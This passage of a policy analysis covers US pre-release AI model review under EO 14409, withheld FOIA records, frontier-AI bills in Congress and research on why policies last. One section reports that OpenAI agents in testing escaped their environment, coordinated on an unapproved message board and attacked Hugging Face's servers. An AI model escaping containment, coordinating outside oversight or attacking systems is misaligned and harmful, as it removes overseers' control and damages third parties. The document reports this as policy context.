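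Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. On 30 October the government refused to release anything, despite an agreement with the nonprofit in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The most detailed account of the refusal is Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from a small news site that summarises the government's list of withheld records. There are 30, totalling 60 pages:

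- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government withheld it as a matter of national security, as information protected by the 2015 cybersecurity statute, and as part of internal deliberations.
- A seven-page draft executive order, dated 24 May, includes discussion of legal authority with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The government treated it as privileged.
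- The other 28 records, 46 pages in all, are messages telling AI developers which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model. The government argued that it had drawn up these lists from the developers' confidential customer lists.

The national security ground is puzzling because that exemption applies only to properly classified information, and in August a White House official had treated the framework as unclassified. The official told reporters that its being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Officials may have classified it later, or the White House official may have been wrong. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal in early November.

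Even without the documents' contents, the draft's date of 24 May shows that officials were working on the order again within three days of the cancelled ceremony. The messages about trusted partners run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were approving early users before the framework existed and continued for at least six weeks after finishing it. This is the best public evidence that the review operates.

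Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because attackers could use a detailed test of hacking skill to improve their own tools. That reasoning applies less clearly to the procedure. The Next Web reported that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy favours the largest developers while smaller and open-source ones cannot see the rules. Outsiders also do not know which models the framework covers. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, writes for Protect Democracy that it applies to certain models whose developers keep their code private. If so, it leaves out models that anyone can download, which the government would find hardest to restrict after release. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, writes that it is unclear whether developers may still share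 models with foreign governments, which matters to the British institute because it also tests American models.

### How the review differs from the 2023 reporting requirement

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on 9 July 2026, found that some of the tasks in EO 14409 resemble those in EO 14110. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, called EO 14409 a "rehash" of proposals that included Biden's. Both presidents wanted the government to learn early what powerful models could do, but their approaches were very different.

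| Subject | Reporting requirement, 2023 | Review framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act | Executive order; government has named no statute |
| Models covered | By default, those trained with more than 10^26 operations | Those above a classified threshold of cyber capability |
| Responsible agency | Commerce Department | NSA decides which models are covered |
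| What developers disclose | Training plans, security measures, ownership of weights, red-team results | The model itself, for up to 30 days |
| Effect on release | None | Government and trusted partners get the model first |
| Risks that count | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, self-replication, evading human control | Cyber capabilities |
| Published rules | Order and proposed rule | Order only |

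Under the voluntary system, the government can test models itself. The mandatory system of 2023 required developers to describe their own tests but did not give the government that access. The Congressional Research Service also expects participants to face probing questions about model design, training data and red-team results, which would informally restore some of the 2023 disclosures.

The new threshold, a cyber benchmark, can catch a small model that is unusually good at hacking, which a limit on computing power would miss. But developers can no longer tell before training whether a model will be covered. They must train it and then ask the NSA, and they cannot check the answer because both the test and the pass mark are classified.

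The list of risks has shrunk the most. EO 14409 would not cover a model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking, although Biden had set a lower threshold for models trained on biological data. The center can still test for biological and chemical risks under its own agreements with developers. The Congressional Research Service describes the overall change as an apparent shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from attack.

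Its researchers also list gaps in the order:

- Major developers may decline to take part.
- Officials may define covered models too narrowly.
- The review period may be too short to find some risks.
- Trump provided no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.
- It is unclear which organisation should do which part of the technical work.
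- Sensitive details about models would accumulate in federal computer systems and could attract attackers.

The events of June and July eased the first problem, since what happened to Anthropic gives developers a strong reason to volunteer, but the researchers could hardly recommend this as a solution. The second problem is more serious if Sacks is right that officials agreed to exclude incremental versions, because several small improvements can add up to a large one without any single version standing out.

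### Memorandum 11, the September pact and the Super Intelligence Force

Three days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on the government's own use of AI for defence and intelligence. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum directs agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff and to work with companies on protecting data centers and AI technology. It also requires the systems they adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

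Safety researchers have long asked for models with those last two qualities, and the memorandum makes them conditions for buying a product. The administration asked for controllable AI when the military was the customer, but EO 14409 does not ask the NSA to check for controllability in models meant for everyone else.

By September, leading developers were calling for a slowdown in AI development, and on 29 September Trump met several of their executives at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Each company promised to maintain strong internal controls, have an independent auditor check whether they work, and create a board committee to review the results.

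Trump called the pact "morally binding", which means that no law enforces it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he praised the companies' "self-policing" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the arrangement. Sacks had opposed the May draft partly because voluntary review might become mandatory. In the pact that Trump signed four months later, the signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the commitments into law over time.

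The pact differs from EO 14409 in what it covers. Internal controls can apply while a company is still building and testing a model, and an auditor can examine the company's practices as well as the model's capabilities. But the company chooses its own auditor, and the government's role is unclear.

The Super Intelligence Force, the task force Trump announced on 4 October, will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported that Clayton would lead it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection and competition. The choice of leaders suggests that Trump now saw AI as a problem for consumers as well as for intelligence agencies. It is unclear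 whether the task force will oversee the September pact, or what it has done since it was announced.

### Whether framing or events brought review back

One reading of this history is that pre-release review could return once officials described it as security, because that let Trump back early scrutiny of AI models without appearing to adopt Biden's policy. Biden had asked for information about powerful models in the name of "safe and reliable AI", and Trump cancelled the request on his first day. Trump's own order has "security" in the title and gives the central decision to the NSA. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House fact sheet on the order, describes it as a way to strengthen cybersecurity, protect infrastructure and keep America ahead.

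Voluntary testing also helped make the order a bridging measure. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it, Bannon's group wanted more oversight, and Sacks defended the final text. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which often favors regulation, welcomed the testing and was relieved that the order avoided mandatory licensing. He and Warner worried that the administration might use the review to punish companies for political reasons.

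The two versions of the order are evidence against this reading. The draft had the same title, statement of purpose and role for the NSA as the order Trump signed, so the framing cannot explain why he rejected one and accepted the other. The framing also did not stop an opponent from associating the draft with "doomers". The length of the government's access did change, and Sacks's position changed with it, so the burden on industry explains Trump's reversal over those twelve days better than the language does.

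The other reading is that events brought review back and officials then described it in the terms available. The timing supports this. BIS had already made a security case for early scrutiny in 2024, but in 2025 the new administration neither required reports nor created a formal review. It began drafting an order only around the time Mythos made the danger hard to dismiss.

Pre-release review could return after Mythos partly because the center already had both agreements with developers and staff who knew how to test models. Framing its work as a security matter had helped preserve that capacity in 2025, although the White House later gave the NSA the leading role and reportedly told the center to pause its public reports.

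Events probably explain why review returned in 2026, while the burden on companies explains why it was voluntary and short. Framing may have mattered most for its scope. But Mythos was a cyber threat, so we would expect the review to concentrate on hacking whether events or framing determined its scope. A different kind of event would make it easier to tell these two explanations apart.

In July, OpenAI models in internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An independent investigation, cited in Protect Democracy's complaint, found that about 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unapproved message board and that about 700 took part in the attack. This was a loss of human control as well as a cyberattack. If events drive policy, the incident should have led the government to test whether models stay within the limits their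 developers set. If officials instead see AI risk mainly as a security problem, they could have treated the incident as further proof that models are good at hacking and left the benchmark unchanged.

The government issued guidance on rogue agents in October, which slightly supports the first reading, but outsiders can't tell whether testing under the framework now covers such behavior. A pre-release review would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, because the agents attacked while OpenAI was still testing them. The September pact comes closer to addressing this problem because its internal controls can apply during development, but it relies on the companies to police themselves.

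## Attempts to write the center and frontier-model rules into law

No law requires AI developers to keep the promises they made in September 2026, or the Commerce Department to maintain its testing center. Members of Congress have tried since 2024 to write the center into law. In 2026 they also proposed binding rules for frontier models, the most advanced AI models. By 4 December 2026, none of these bills had become law.

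### What a statute protects and what it leaves exposed

A president can revoke an order with a signature, but repealing a statute requires the House and Senate to pass a new one and the president to sign it. If the president vetoes it, two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and a party seldom has that many seats. A minority of senators can therefore usually block a repeal, but it can also keep the law from passing in the first place.

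A statute would stop a commerce secretary from abolishing the center, but it would not guarantee funding or staff. Congress can authorise a sum and then not appropriate it, and an administration can leave posts empty.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, a broad bill. The commerce secretary would appoint the center's director, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Trahan's office. Unless the law also protected directors from dismissal, the department could still replace one within days, as it did with Collin Burns.

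Officials also have to interpret whatever duties Congress gives them. The same draft would direct the center to evaluate AI systems, but the center could arguably comply by testing only Chinese models. Deadlines and a duty to publish would leave less room for such narrow readings, although OMB was years late with the AI guidance that Congress required in 2020.

### How the 2024 bills failed

AISI had unusually broad support in 2024. Americans for Responsible Innovation and ITI, a technology trade association, led a coalition of more than 45 companies and groups that wanted Congress to authorise it. Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, backed the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have authorised the institute. The House Science Committee approved nine bipartisan AI bills in one day that September, which Axios took as a sign that lawmakers hoped to act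 before the end of the year.

Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, killed Young's bill. He argued that it was a way for the Biden administration to over-regulate AI, Axios reported in early 2025. AISI's testing was voluntary, so the bill would not have directly over-regulated AI, but a permanent testing body could later acquire powers over companies.

Cruz's spokesman also said that committee Republicans saw AISI as built on an "alarmist notion that AI is 'unsafe.'" This is some of the clearest evidence that risk framing reduced support for a measure, because an influential opponent's office objected to the idea in the institute's name. But the spokesman spoke after the bill had died, and Cruz reportedly killed it over regulation.

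Young had offered to change the institute's name if that would help. Obernolte had already proposed renaming it in a House bill, but that bill did not become law either, so a new name was probably not enough to overcome the other obstacles in 2024. After Trump took office, Young waited to see what the administration wanted before reintroducing his bill. He was among the Republican senators who resisted gutting NIST.

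Other senators tried changing the language more thoroughly. In 2024, two Republicans, a Democrat and an independent proposed federal oversight of the most advanced models. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jack Reed, presented the proposal as protection against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. A later Senate bill, whose title began "Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence", would have created an "Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office" in the Commerce Department, according to congressional records. That bill failed too, though it came late in the year and had little time to attract votes.

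### Obernolte's bill to codify the center

Obernolte tried again in June 2026 with H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026). MeriTalk traces his plan to codify the center to the recommendations of a bipartisan House task force he co-led in the previous Congress. The bill's stated purpose is to establish a center that will ensure "continued United States leadership" in AI research, development and evaluation. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29–0 on 25 June, a week after he introduced it.

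The bill would name the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation, replacing "Standards" in the 2025 name with "Security" and keeping the initials CAISI. The department has since renamed the center again, so the bill as written would give it a fourth name.

According to the House Science Committee, the bill is meant to help the government identify and reduce AI risks, improve coordination with industry, and promote secure and trustworthy systems. Members added three duties by voice vote:

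- ensuring the development of standards for AI agents;
- research on explainability and interpretability;
- assessing trends in autonomous AI research and development, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI.

The last two matter a great deal to people who worry about losing control of AI, but Lutnick's list of tasks for the center includes neither. The committee's summary mentions neither a duty to publish results nor protection for the director. If the bill itself has neither, it would not prevent another halt to publication or another sudden change of leadership.

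Funding and staffing caused more difficulty than the center's duties. The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, Roll Call reported. That is twice the center's 2026 appropriation but less than the $27 million Trump requested for 2027. Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know how much the center needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove a cap on the number of technical experts the center could hire. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, withdrew a proposal on appropriations and the repayment of loans, which mattered because the center had borrowed part of its budget.

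In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, the committee's Republican chair said the center might need even more money than the amendments proposed, but he wanted to avoid anything that could "undermine future progress on the bill". Members could agree unanimously partly because they had postponed the question of funding.

The bill then stalled. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 AI bills House committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. In mid-November, the American Institute of Physics' tracker page for the bill, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (AIP, 2026), still listed the committee vote as the latest action, and there is no sign of a floor vote since. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce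 it. The same applies to the bill to codify NAIRR.

### From the July FRONTIER Act to three rival proposals

California, New York and Illinois have enacted their own laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier developers, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In December 2025, Trump signed EO 14365, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

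Whether a federal law should override these state laws became a central issue in the negotiations over frontier models. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the first version of their FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as Biden's reporting requirement, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Developers that spent more on AI would face more duties, including safety frameworks, independent audits and reports of serious incidents.

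The bill explicitly addressed the dangers of frontier models. The bill text in *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as one involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Obernolte said the bill would "protect Americans from catastrophic risk", give developers clear rules and keep the United States in the lead, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026).

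In exchange, companies would get a single set of rules. According to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a critique on the online forum LessWrong, the July bill would have stopped states from passing new laws on frontier developers' transparency, audits and incident reporting. The bill would also have let the commerce secretary order developers to suspend or restrict a model, even one used only inside the company. The critique finds that the bill did little to establish the office that would carry all this out. This would leave the office's staffing and structure to the administration.

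Democrat Scott Peters supported the July bill, preferring uniform standards to separate state rules, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. In August, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models and hold a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). It is unclear whether that vote took place.

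Senate negotiators were considering a similar exchange in September. Their draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models while overriding state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Two days later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and other groups in asking senators for binding federal standards that states could add to. They described the risks of advanced AI as "catastrophic and plausibly existential" in their letter.

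By early December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act and there were two other proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three. Each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Subject | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft |
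|---|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Approval before a model's release | Government-set safety standards that models must meet |
| Who examines models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside AI companies |
| Use inside a company | Not covered by the comparison | Not covered by the comparison | Tests before internal use as well as release |
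| Main backers | Trahan (Democrat) | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |

The MONITOR Act is the closest to what the Trump administration already does, and Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise the current approach. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has also told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, a counterpart to the independent verification proposed in Congress. Under these bills, a future president could not end such checks simply by changing policy.

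The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The center could also require companies to set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, and to maintain a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Cruz seems to have feared this kind of development in 2024, when the center could only ask companies to cooperate. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start, but the commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models.

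Sponsors describe different purposes. In an announcement carried by Targeted News Service, Schiff promises oversight of the "most dangerous" AI development. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs refers to models that escaped their test environments and hacked other companies, and argues that "no industry gets to police itself". Beyer mentions recent incidents and experts' warnings. Maloy, the only Republican, doesn't mention catastrophe. She wants companies to show that "they've done their homework", and likes the bill's clear rules, outside checks and freedom for Utah to set its own safeguards. The SAFE AI Act is therefore a bridging measure as well as a risk-based one.

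### What the votes show about framing

The bill to codify the center, officially about American leadership, won a unanimous committee vote, while Congress has passed none of the bills about dangerous models. This contrast suggests that neutral framing helps, but we would expect it even if framing made no difference, because the bills place different burdens on companies. The center's bill mainly gives work to a government laboratory, whereas the others would make companies pay for audits, accept delays or risk lawsuits.

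The center's bill was not purely neutral either, since Babin connected it with cybersecurity for critical infrastructure. Valerie Foushee, a Democratic cosponsor, presented parts of the same package as "frontier AI safety" in her office's *Rep. Foushee-led Generative AI Labeling, Frontier AI Safety, and Data Center Measures* (2026). On the same day, the committee voted 29–0 for a voluntary national program to collect reports of AI flaws and failures, which it said would improve understanding of "safety and security issues". Republicans on the committee were evidently willing to support work on AI risks when it imposed nothing on companies.

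Obernolte's record also suggests that the language of risk was not decisive. Two years after opposing Biden's reporting requirement, he sponsored a bill with the same computing threshold, heavier duties and an explicit definition of catastrophe. This time Congress would make the rules, and companies would gain protection from new state laws. He has not formally joined Trahan's revised version, which lacks that protection, though she says they are still talking. Maloy's support for the SAFE AI Act shows that some Republicans do not require protection from state laws.

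Cost does less to explain why Young's bill failed in 2024, because the bill concerned an institute whose testing was voluntary. Cruz's objection to "alarmist" ideas may have played a part. But by June 2026 much more than the name had changed. Republicans now controlled the administration that would run the center, so they had less reason to fear how a permanent testing body would be used, and Mythos had given both parties a concrete reason to want one.

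## Arguments for neutral framing and evidence from other policies

The House Science Committee voted unanimously to codify the US center without its members having to agree on how dangerous AI is. Advocates of bridging measures have borrowed a theory of such agreements from legal scholars. Whether the agreements last is a separate question. Political scientists have studied how long American policies survive, but without focusing on framing. The 2025 cuts to federal research grants offer more direct evidence about wording.

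### Agreeing on a measure without agreeing on the reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called these "incompletely theorized agreements". In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he explains that people in a legal dispute can agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, while disagreeing about fundamental principles. If they get stuck on an abstraction, they move to something more specific. Sunstein considers this a source of social stability and a way for people with different beliefs to show each other respect. His Tanner Lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, extend the idea from courts to democratic discussion.

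For example, the companies and groups that campaigned to write the AI Safety Institute into law could all support a laboratory that tests AI models, but they would probably have had more trouble agreeing on a preamble explaining why the country needed one.

Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, also describes agreements on abstract formulations, such as freedom of speech, whose supporters may disagree about particular cases. "Trustworthy AI" is one such formulation. Almost anyone can support it, but an agency cannot work out from it what to do, so a bridging measure has to be more concrete.

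Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They wanted researchers concerned about AI's present harms to cooperate with those concerned about its long-term dangers on policies both groups could support. They thought this approach was most suitable when action is urgent and the underlying disagreement is unlikely to end soon.

Stix and Maas called an incompletely theorized agreement a "stopgap" and warned that it might suddenly break down when a new question arises. They also warned that a carelessly worded agreement could become another set of vague AI principles with little effect on policy. They acknowledged that recommending such agreements takes a side, because it assumes that AI policy is urgent and that the deeper debates are hard to settle.

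The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached a similar recommendation from a different starting point. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that policymakers should try to reduce uncertainty and rely on resilience to deal with catastrophic risks. According to a summary by the Austin ML Journal Club (2025), they think governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, because those estimates lack the kind of evidence that insurers use to set prices. They would rather fund research on risks that arise when people use AI, and build systems to monitor those risks.

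The summary lists four groups of resilience measures:

- protecting democratic institutions and civil society;
- building the technical and policy skills that effective defences require;
- measures that help however AI develops;
- measures that make sense only if AI remains under human control.

People who expect very different futures can support the first three groups, but someone who doubts that humans will keep control of AI has little reason to rely on the fourth.

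Narayanan and Kapoor's argument supports bridging measures better than it supports neutral framing. They discuss accidents, misuse and misalignment openly, and a later guide to their essay adds that resilience also helps against more diffuse risks. A measure can therefore be sensible under many forecasts even if its backers name a specific danger. For example, a program to fix software flaws is useful whether or not its title mentions risk.

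In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and others (2025) later looked for shared ground with people who expect AI to change the world much faster, and found that the two camps largely agreed on policy priorities and on what to expect from AI in the near term. However, the agreement covers the period before the possible arrival of "strong" artificial general intelligence. If only one camp came to believe that this period was over, the agreement could break down in the way Stix and Maas feared.

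### Redirection, weak defenders and suspicious opponents

A measure without a stated purpose is easier to redirect. A center told only to evaluate AI systems could, for instance, test nothing but Chinese ones.

Supporters of neutral framing can reply that a stated purpose did not protect the AI Safety Institute's original tasks either, and that Congress could require specific duties, such as publishing test results, without making any claim about danger. This is a good reply, but it works only for duties that legislators anticipate. When a new kind of model appears, a stated purpose gives staff and courts some guidance on what the law was for.

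Another worry is that people who support a measure for different reasons will not defend it very hard. Even a major reform can lose parts without much of a fight. Scheffler (2024) finds that Congress or the courts have repealed or cut back several of the most consequential provisions of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, in some cases before they took effect and in others "with remarkably little fanfare". Scheffler partly blames "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs", the tension between getting a law passed and making it last.

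A neutral description may involve the same tradeoff. It can win votes from people who dislike talk of AI risk, but it may leave the measure's strongest supporters unsure whether the government is still doing the work they care about. Senator Budd, for example, defended the center mainly by citing its reports on Chinese software. Someone who valued those reports would have had less reason to object if the center had stopped testing American models.

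The usual reply to this worry is that people often defend a program because they benefit from it, whatever they think of its official purpose. A university that receives free computing time from NAIRR has a reason to write to its senators in support of the program, even if nobody there has an opinion on AI risk.

Opponents may also learn to recognize a policy's purpose despite its label. Presenting Biden's reporting rule as an industry survey did not win over its critics, and an anonymous source dismissed Trump's May 2026 draft order as something for "doomers" despite its security framing. Neutral framing may still help with people who have not yet formed an opinion, or who have too many programs to review to read beyond the titles. The research grants that officials reviewed in 2025 offer a way to test the second possibility.

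### What makes American policies last

Most executive orders are never formally revoked. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, studied orders revoked between 1937 and 2013 using survival analysis, which estimates how long things last and what makes them end sooner. She found that an order's fixed features and the political climate it later faced both affected how long it lasted.

Later research extended her data to January 2021 and estimated the size of some effects. If the next president came from the other party, he was about 4.5 percentage points more likely to revoke an order during his first full term. That is large relative to the average chance of 11%, but most orders still survived. Presidents were about three points more likely to revoke an order if the issuing president's party had also controlled Congress.

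Presidents sometimes revoke old orders in bulk, which complicates the evidence. In 1986 Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 at once, most of them obsolete, and Thrower's main effects are weaker if that batch is left out. Trump's 78 revocations in January 2025 were a political statement rather than a clearing out of obsolete orders, but they also show why counting revoked orders can be misleading.

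The extended data also suggest an explanation unrelated to wording. Presidents revoked 21% of the orders that directly sold, moved or set aside government property or personnel, compared with 30% of other orders. In some cases revocation would have achieved little. For instance, Obama's administration recalled certain military equipment from local police in 2015, and much of it had become scrap metal by the time Trump revoked the order in 2017.

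AI programs that build capacity tend to leave behind computers, data centers or trained staff, while a duty to file reports leaves very little once the reports stop. Capacity measures could therefore last longer than reporting rules even if the government's framing had no effect.

Federal agencies are less secure than their reputation suggests. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, followed 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. The government had terminated 251 of them, or 59% (Lewis gives 62%), by the end of that period. He used a Cox model, a kind of survival analysis, to estimate how different circumstances affected a surviving agency's yearly risk of termination.

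In this model, a coefficient b multiplies the risk by e^b, so a positive coefficient raises the risk and a negative one lowers it. The table shows some of the results from Lewis's first model.

| Circumstance | Coefficient | Yearly risk multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| President from a different party than when the agency began | 0.52 | 1.7 |
| Same party controls the White House and Congress | 0.67 | 2.0 |
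| Wartime | 0.96 | 2.6 |
| Agency meant to be temporary | 1.30 | 3.7 |
| Agency created by statute | −0.73 | 0.5 |
| Agency has its own line in the budget | −0.14 | 0.9, too close to 1 to be sure of any effect |

The AI Safety Institute began under a Democratic president and a divided Congress. By late January 2025, Republicans controlled the presidency and both chambers. For an agency in that position, these changes alone would multiply the yearly risk of termination by:

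e^(0.52 + 0.67) = e^1.19 ≈ 3.3

If Congress had created the agency by statute, its risk would have been about half as high:

e^(1.19 − 0.73) = e^0.46 ≈ 1.6

Both figures use the same baseline, an agency without a statute under a friendly president and divided government. A statute would therefore have offset a good deal of the political change, but not all of it.

These numbers are only a rough guide to the institute's chances. Lewis left out offices too small to appear in the government's official manual, which probably would have excluded a body with 30 staff inside NIST. He also did not count a renaming as a termination unless the agency's location and functions changed too, so the center would count as surviving. His method detects whether an agency was abolished, but not whether it lost its director or stopped publishing.

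Lewis's results suggest that the effort to codify the center was sensible. They give less reason to rely on its small appropriation, because having a separate budget line made no clear difference to whether agencies survived.

Programs have a particularly dangerous youth. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, the political scientist Eric Patashnik cites research by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell on the lives and deaths of federal programs. In the first ten years after Congress creates a program, the yearly chance that it will end or change substantially is 4% to 5%. If that chance stayed the same each year, between 34% and 40% of programs would end or change within a decade:

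1 − 0.96^10 ≈ 0.34, and 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

Their 2010 study covers domestic programs established since the early 1970s. It found that a program was in more danger when the party balance in Congress had shifted away from that of the Congress that created it. Such a shift differs from a change of president, and it matters for AI measures that Congress may write into law. Apart from a few provisions based on the 2020 statutes, the measures in dispute in 2025 were all less than five years old.

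Patashnik's own book, *Reforms at Risk* (2008), focuses more on why some reforms last. It compares case studies of several major reforms, so it gives no effect size like Lewis's. In his account, reforms last when they weaken the groups that benefited from the old policy and encourage new groups to invest in the new one. For example, Congress kept airline deregulation as airlines built their businesses around it. After the 1986 tax reform removed many tax breaks, Congress soon began adding new ones because the reform had created few organised defenders.

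Presidents can start the same process without Congress. *Persistent Unilateral Action* uses a mathematical model of politics to show how an executive action can last by strengthening the interest groups that favor it. A sympathetic president may help a weak group become strong enough to soften later opposition.

This research fits the AI cases fairly well. Established DNA synthesis companies and NAIRR's users stood to gain from the measures affecting them, while chipmakers and the developers covered by Biden's reporting requirement mostly faced costs. Any benefit from the developers' reports went to the general public, which rarely lobbies the Commerce Department.

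None of these works was designed to measure framing. Lewis's model, for example, includes unemployment and war but nothing about how politicians justified an agency. The works therefore cannot rule out an effect of framing, but they show that party control, legal basis and organised beneficiaries affect survival.

### Wording and the 2025 research grant cuts

The cuts to research grants come much closer to a test of wording, because officials searched thousands of grants for particular terms. In early 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) terminated 2,291 active grants worth $2.45 billion (Oliveira, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers’ demographic groups*). Many of the cuts followed Trump's orders against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs and "gender ideology".

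Court filings later showed that NIH, NSF, the Defense Department and the National Endowment for the Humanities had used lists of keywords to choose which grants to cancel, instead of assessing each grant individually, Higher Ed Dive reported. NSF took its list from a 2024 report by Senator Ted Cruz, who also blocked the bill to authorise the AI Safety Institute that year. The list included ordinary words such as "institutional" and "historically". NIH cancelled a study of gestational diabetes among Asian Americans after flagging the phrase "health equality".

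Some cancelled grants may contain flagged words by coincidence. The Grant Witness database marks flagged words in NIH grants, but includes a caveat that officials may not have used those words to select the grants, and that terms like "bias" have several scientific meanings. Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025* describes a cancelled grant on immune cells in the retina that mentioned the cells' "diversity", though the reason for the cancellation is unclear.

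The most detailed evidence on wording comes from grants that NIH kept. In March 2025, NIH told staff to identify awards that contained DEI language but did not support DEI activities, and to request new versions without that language. This came close to officially offering to keep the work if researchers described it differently.

*Still funded, no longer counted* (Xie, Zhang and Wang, 2026) compares the summaries of continuing NIH awards in fiscal 2024 and 2025. Of the 5,461 awards whose 2024 summaries contained at least one of 235 screening terms, 39.7% contained none a year later. The figure for the previous year was 0.08%. NIH only introduced the 235-term screen in December 2025, so the paper uses the list to measure the changes, not as a record of what officials had searched for earlier.

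Summaries that used a term in the sense officials disliked lost it in 40.6% of cases, while those that used it only incidentally, as in "a minority of cells", lost it in 2.4%. The editors therefore did not simply delete words by machine.

The new wording often changed more than the label. Xie and colleagues asked reviewers to compare both versions of 70 summaries that had stopped naming a racial or ethnic population. In 49, the edit had changed a stated aim, intervention or other part of the research that concerned the population. In 20, only the wording had changed. The effect on the research itself is less clear. Researchers ended 4.5% of the active clinical trials linked to summaries that dropped a population's name, compared with 2.5% where the summary stayed the same, but the difference could be due to chance.

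The edits also affected public records. NIH uses software to sort grants into spending categories based on their text. Among projects previously counted as minority health research, 99.4% of those with unchanged summaries stayed in the category, compared with 15.7% of those whose summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic population. The government was still funding these projects but no longer counted many of them as minority health research. Federal spending on AI safety could become similarly hard to measure if "safety" were replaced with "performance" in every project summary.

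Rewording did not help where officials objected to the subject itself. Xie and colleagues found termination records for 46.7% of awards that named sexual and gender minorities, compared with 4.8% of all awards. After they accounted for the number of listed terms, the NIH institute and the type of grant, the rate for these awards was still 37.8 percentage points higher. The difference was 3.2 points for awards naming Hispanic populations and close to zero for those naming Black populations. Many of the terminated grants on sexual and gender minorities were later marked as possibly reinstated, and the gap in grants still listed as terminated was seven points.

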